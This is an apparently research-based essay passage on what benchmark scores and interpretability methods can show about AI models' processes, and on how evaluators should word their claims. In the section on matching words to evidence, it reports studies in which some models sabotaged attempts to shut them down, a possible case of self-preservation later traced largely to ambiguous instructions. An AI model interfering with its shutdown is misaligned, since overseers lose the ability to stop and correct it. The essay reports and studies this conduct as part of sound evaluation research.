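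Zhong and colleagues compared two trained networks that both got every sum right. A network normally arranges the numbers in several circles, each in a different order, so two numbers that are opposite each other in one circle are closer together in another. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the first network failed completely for pairs at particular distances, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The second network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The researchers concluded that networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms.

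Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the same two networks and studied whole groups of neurons together. In both, the first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in the disc shape that the pizza algorithm would produce. They found nearly the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs, and concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

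*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two networks as versions of one abstract algorithm, but accepts that they differ at a lower level. The algorithm combines several partial clues about the answer to find the number that fits them best. Much of the dispute is about how similar two computations have to be to count as the same process. If one accountant adds a column of figures from the top and another adds it from the bottom, whether they use the same process depends on whether the order of addition matters.

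The 2023 study therefore no longer proves that trained networks do this task in two different ways. It still shows why perfect scores can't establish whether two networks work the same way, since both networks scored perfectly and researchers who examined their neurons came to opposite conclusions. Anyone who claims that a network uses a particular process also has to state how detailed that claim is meant to be.

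### Cognitive names for parts of a model

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tests how accurately linear probes can identify each Bloom level from a model's activations at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from correctly labeled examples to predict the label using a weighted sum of the activations.

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its categories come from the text the model was reading, not from anything discovered in the network. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that separates "analyse" questions from "remember" questions. We would expect this of any model that reads the questions properly, because the two kinds tend to use different words. A probe could do well by detecting words like "list" and "compare", even if the model answered both kinds of question in the same way.

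Evaluators could check this with questions whose wording suggests a different process from the one they require, such as the question about a teacher who creates a curriculum, which doesn't require the test-taker to create anything. If a probe labels that question "create", it is detecting the topic. Even a probe that labeled such questions correctly would show only that the model's activations contain information about the type of question. To learn whether the model uses that information to answer, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the model's method changed too.

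Lindsey and colleagues instead started with a mechanism and then chose a psychological word for it. They describe "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" that they say let the model know the extent of its own knowledge. When a prompt asks about a person, a group of features makes the model more likely to say it doesn't know. If the name is familiar, other features suppress that reply and the model answers. The researchers tested this by asking about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. It normally declined to answer, but when they activated the features for known answers, it claimed that he plays chess.

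The test is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for calling it "metacognition". Anthropic reports that the model can make things up when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This suggests that the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which usually, but not always, matches whether the model knows the answer. Jacoby made a similar distinction between finding a word familiar and recollecting where it came from. "Suppresses refusal when the name is familiar" would describe the circuit more accurately than "metacognition", and would also help users predict when the model will make mistakes.

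### Evidence for a process claim

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to support a process claim. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggested that the model moves six places around it. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both processes always give the right month, so no test item could distinguish them by correct answers alone.

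They predict different things inside the model, because only the second has a stage that represents 14. Feucht and colleagues found that the model combined the two inputs at layer 18. They could not find the circle of months in the activations for the answer there, and it did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. They did find patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which suit ordinary decimal addition and have no special connection with the 12 months.

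They then copied part of the layer-18 activations from one question into another. If the model had been adding, copying from the question about August into a plain sum should have made it answer 14. Across such tests it gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting those in which it answered 100 too high, such as 114, an odd side effect. It never answered with a month. The activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. When the researchers copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

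Finally, they tested the explanation on tasks they had not used to build it. They trained probes only on plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, shifting the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally moved as predicted, but the researchers had to make the changes very strong, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer.

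The same method helped to explain mistakes. The model often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October". Feucht and colleagues copied its activations into a plain sum and found that it had computed the correct intermediate total in 63 per cent of the tests on questions it got wrong. It could add 20 and 10, but had trouble turning 30 into a month.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this study to connect the word "understands" to a mechanism. It holds that to say a model understands something is to claim that what we would find inside the model would justify trusting it. The paper argues that a general circuit for addition gives us reason to expect correct answers to new questions, as long as the model keeps using it. That is reasonable for the addition step, but a reliable addition step doesn't make the whole process reliable. The model got only 82 per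 cent of the questions about months right even when the interval was a year or less, mostly because it failed when the answer passed the end of the year.

Feucht and colleagues' study combines four kinds of evidence: a specified process, a predicted internal signature of that process, an intervention with the predicted effect, and a test on new items. The table applies these to an invented claim that a model finds contradictions in contracts by comparing every pair of clauses.

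| Evidence | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A specified process | The researchers state in advance that the model compares clauses two at a time | The description would fit any method that finds the contradiction |
| An internal signature | Activations represent a conflict between clauses 4 and 9 before the model answers | The conflict appears only after the model has started to write its answer |
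| An intervention | Replacing the representation of clause 9 with that of a harmless clause makes the model report no contradiction | The model still reports the contradiction |
| New items | The same signature and effect appear in leases and employment contracts | They appear only in the contracts used to find them |

One negative result wouldn't always refute the claim. If the model still reports the contradiction after the intervention, it may have a second route to the answer, as it did with Dallas and Austin. Researchers would then have to block both routes or make a weaker claim.

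The claim "the model analyses the contract" would fail at the first row of the table because it doesn't specify a method. Analysis means breaking material into parts and finding how they relate, which a model could do by comparing pairs of clauses, sorting them by topic, or building a list of obligations and checking each new clause against it. These methods should produce different activations and respond differently to the same intervention. Researchers would need to choose one before they could test for it.

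## How evaluators can state the limits

An evaluator who has only a model's scores can't say how the model reached its answers, but can still usefully describe the tasks and what the model can do. Suppose a benchmark has a task labelled "analyse", in which a model has to find the two clauses that contradict each other in each of 200 short leases. One model succeeds on 124 of the leases, or 62 per cent.

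| Claim | A sentence the evaluator may write | Evidence it needs | A sentence that overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | "We found no way to do this task reliably without relating clauses to each other." | Serious attempts to find shortcuts, such as picking the two clauses that share the most words, and a check that the leases are new to the model | "Every right answer involved analysis." |
| Ability | "The model finds the contradiction in about 62 per cent of short English leases." | A fair sample of new leases, several wordings of the instructions, and an estimate of uncertainty | "The model is weak at analysis." |
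| Process | "On these leases, the model compares clauses in pairs before it answers." | A specified method, signs of it inside the model, an intervention with the predicted effect, and a test on new leases | "The model analyses leases as a lawyer does." |

The demand sentence mentions the search for shortcuts because one new shortcut could disprove the claim. The ability sentence specifies short English leases because the evaluator tested only those.

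### When a label can name an ability

The claim that the model is weak at analysis covers much more than leases. To justify it, an evaluator would have to show that tasks labelled "analyse" measure something in common, and that tasks with other labels measure something different.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias", and ranked the models on each benchmark. They then checked whether the rankings agreed more closely within a label than across labels.

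Capability labels often failed this test, because rankings agreed as closely between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. Rankings from benchmarks that shared a safety label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, than between benchmarks with the same label.

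An evaluator can apply a statistic from the study to a single benchmark:

*R* = (mean |ρ| with benchmarks under another label) − (mean |ρ| with benchmarks under its own label)

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation between two rankings of the models. Suppose the lease benchmark has an average correlation of 0.80 with "remember" benchmarks and 0.55 with other "analyse" benchmarks. *R* is then 0.25, which is a reason to doubt the label. Desai and colleagues found this pattern in BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure bias, which ranked models more like the "reasoning" benchmarks than like the other "bias" benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ-accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

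A low correlation between two benchmarks with the same label doesn't show which one is flawed. Their makers may also have defined the label in different but reasonable ways, so evaluators need to publish their definitions.

### What a statement of limits should contain

Many benchmark makers do not define clearly enough what they measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the articles they reviewed defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested.

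The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.524, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

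The review ends with eight recommendations and a checklist for each. Several apply directly to labelled tasks:

- Define the phenomenon and say what the definition leaves out.
- Test separately for unrelated demands, such as a difficult answer format.
- Check whether the questions were in the training data, and keep some unpublished.
- Report the uncertainty of scores.
- Examine errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
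- Explain why the chosen tasks represent the phenomenon.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K and judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. But GSM8K's makers also present it as a test of reasoning, and Bean and colleagues ask for more clarity where the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They suggest that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skip.

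The checklist does not ask whether the scores support a claim about process. For a benchmark with task labels, a statement of limits should include:

- what each label means
- who assigned the labels, and how closely the labellers agreed after correcting for chance
- what the evaluator assumes the model saw in training, and which tools it could use
- which claim the scores support, and for which tasks
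- which claims they do not support
- what evidence would justify a stronger claim

Agreement with human judges belongs on this list, but it can't replace the other items. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) audited a deception benchmark whose makers reported 97.1 per cent agreement. They found that 18 per cent of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the model's answer.

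The disclaimers for the knowledge-graph tasks and for Google DeepMind's framework cover only part of the list.

| What to state | Knowledge-graph tasks | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the labels | A definition of each label | A definition of each faculty |
| Labellers and agreement | Missing | No labelled test set yet, but a proposal for independent checks |
| Prior exposure | Missing | A request for unpublished questions |
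| Claim the scores or labels support | Minimum requirements of the tasks | What a system can do, compared with adults |
| Claims they do not support | That models use these processes "in a human sense" | How the system does the tasks |
| Evidence needed to go further | Missing | Studies linking scores to real-world performance, but nothing about process |

Todorovikj and colleagues define "apply" as correctly executing a known procedure, so the missing information about prior exposure matters for the knowledge-graph labels. If a model has had no exposure to the procedure, it has to work one out, and the label no longer fits. Readers could also take the words "in a human sense" to imply that models do go through these processes in some other sense.

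Sun and colleagues warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. This rules out one kind of claim about process, but readers of a labelled benchmark could not learn from the warning alone what the labels mean or who assigned them.

### Matching words to evidence

Gupta and colleagues separate three levels of evidence in research on AI misbehaviour, where terms such as "deception" and "self-preservation" can suggest that a model has intentions. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens and requires researchers to intervene and test other explanations.

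They ask researchers to state which level they are aiming for and to weaken any conclusion that goes beyond it. For example, Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and studied this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. The models did interfere with the shutdown, but that alone did not show that they were trying to preserve themselves.

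A score on the leases is behavioural evidence. The three levels do not exactly match the demand, ability and process claims. A demand claim is about the task, so none of the levels corresponds to it. Causal-mechanistic evidence can also support claims other than process claims, because the cause may be a prompt or something in training. For example, an evaluator could show that long clauses cause the model's errors without learning what steps the model takes to compare them.

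Gupta and colleagues also want researchers to tie human-like terms to something observable. They suggest that "deception" might mean systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. This is easy to measure, but the definition would also cover a model whose errors were persuasive and unintended. As a table heading, "makes evaluators less accurate" would be clearer than "deception".

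### One result rewritten

Suppose the benchmark with the leases also has 300 geography questions labelled "remember", and the model answers 273 of them (91 per cent) correctly. The evaluators write in their abstract that "the model remembers well but struggles to analyse". Their limitations paragraph is one sentence: "Our labels do not imply human-like cognition."

| Part of the paper | Original | Rewrite |
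|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "The model remembers well but struggles to analyse." | "The model answered 91 per cent of our geography questions correctly and found the contradictory clauses in 62 per cent of short leases." |
| Table title | "Cognitive abilities of the model" | "Correct answers by type of task" |
| Column headings | "Remember" and "Analyse" | "State a geographical fact" and "Find two contradictory clauses in a lease" |

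The new limitations paragraph could read as follows:

> We use "remember" for questions about widely published facts, and "analyse" for tasks that involve relating parts of a text to each other. Two of us assigned the labels independently (kappa 0.83). We assume that the facts were in the model's training data. We wrote the leases after its training ended and kept them private, and the model could not search the web. The 95 per cent margins of error are about three percentage points for geography and seven for the leases. In 22 of its 76 failures on the leases, the model found the right clauses but quoted them instead of giving their numbers. Counting these answers as correct would raise the score to 73 per cent. The scores do not show how well the model does other kinds of analysis or how it reaches its answers. To claim a general ability to analyse, we would need other kinds of tasks and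 evidence that models' scores on them are correlated. To claim that the model uses a particular process, we would need to specify the process, find signs of it inside the model, and show that changing them has the predicted effect on its answers about new leases.

The rewritten abstract leaves out "well" and "struggles" because the two scores have no common scale. Questions about obscure villages would have lowered the geography score, and leases with fewer clauses would probably have raised the lease score.

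An evaluator who wants to compare the model's scores in geography and on the leases could give the same tasks to people, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Suppose the model's 91 per cent in geography beats 80 per cent of adults, and its 62 per cent on the leases beats 95 per cent. Compared with people, the model would then be stronger on the leases, even though its score there is lower.

### Where readers will see the limits

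A good limitations paragraph may not help readers much if the title, chart and abstract give the opposite impression. Todorovikj and colleagues put their disclaimer in the body but not in the abstract. Burnell and colleagues also explain only in the body that their taxonomy leaves open how a system does a task, while in the abstract they promise a "cognitive profile" of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

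Burnell and Kelly's public announcement of the framework also omits the restriction. It describes metacognition as "knowledge and monitoring of one's own cognitive processes". Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably take a high score to mean that a system monitors its own thinking.

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether disclaimers change how people interpret benchmark scores. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, asked 300 clinicians to read one abstract each. All the abstracts concluded that a treatment worked, but half of them included up to two sentences about the limits of the evidence. Readers' confidence in the results, rated from 0 to 10, averaged 4.4 with the limitations and 4.6 without them, a difference that could easily be due to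 chance.

These clinicians had all published clinical trials, and Yavchitz and colleagues warn that other readers might respond differently. Experts may already allow for unstated limitations. The trial also kept each abstract's favourable conclusion, so it tested the effect of adding a caveat to a strong claim, not of weakening the claim.

Rewriting the abstract seems to matter more than adding a disclaimer further down. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial by Boutron and colleagues, in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin, meaning wording that misrepresents a study's results. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* reports a similar effect among 900 patients and carers who read news stories.

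Caveats can still be useful. In experiments with news reports about science, readers judged researchers to be more cautious when the reports included caveats. This result does not show whether readers also believed the findings less.

Replacing human-like words may achieve little by itself. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people who had read articles about AI. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. In the combined results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording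 on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

A separate group of participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading session could change people's views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, though they don't rule out small effects or effects that build up over time.

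None of their questions was about what a test score shows. Researchers could study how people interpret a score by showing them the original and rewritten versions of the lease result, then asking how well they think the model would do on a different task and whether they think it works the way a lawyer does.

### Neutral labels, defined labels or none

Alternatively, evaluators could stop using psychological words as labels. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) cites a 1993 proposal by Shneiderman to replace verbs such as "think" and "understand" with more mechanical ones such as "compute", "search" and "retrieve". But mechanical verbs can also imply a particular process. For example, "the model retrieved the capital of Peru" implies that the model had stored the fact. To avoid this, evaluators need labels that describe the test item, such as "state a geographical fact".

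Neutral labels of this kind are longer and harder to group. Huber and Niklaus would have needed dozens of them for their 43 tasks. A designer could also more easily miss gaps, such as the lack of "evaluate" tasks about knowledge graphs.

Evaluators can also keep the psychological labels and define them. This preserves the connection with research on people, which Ibrahim and Cheng accept has been useful. But the definitions usually appear far from the chart, and a reader who sees only a bar marked "analyse" will probably give the word its everyday meaning.

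Evaluators could also drop the labels. This would prevent readers from misinterpreting them, but readers would have to make sense of a long list of tasks or rely on one overall average, which can hide serious weaknesses.

The best compromise is to describe the test items in abstracts, charts and table headings, and keep psychological labels for the methods section, where they help designers choose tasks. If scores on benchmarks with the same label correlate with each other, and correlate less with scores on benchmarks under other labels, evaluators have a reason to add the label to the headings.

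### Whether caution makes results unreadable

Critics could object that nobody will read results written this way. In addressing a version of this objection, Gupta and colleagues accept that technical language can obscure urgent risks and that words like "deception" help researchers decide what to look for. They respond that researchers can keep such words if each study defines them concretely.

The rewritten abstract sentence about the leases is 15 words longer than the original, but a law firm reading it learns which task the model failed and how often. The detailed limits can stay in the body of the paper, as long as the abstract doesn't contradict them.

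Research on health news also suggests that caveats need not put journalists off. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found that 63 per cent of press releases with caveats about cause and effect led to news stories, compared with 47 per cent of those without. Other differences between the press releases could explain this gap. But *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, found that news coverage was about the same whether researchers suggested adding such caveats to a press release (53 per cent) or not (56 per cent).

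Caution may still reduce a result's reach on social media, where people share posts about scientific findings less often when the wording is more uncertain. But evaluators can be accurate without sounding uncertain, for example with a headline like "Model misses contradictions in four out of ten short leases."
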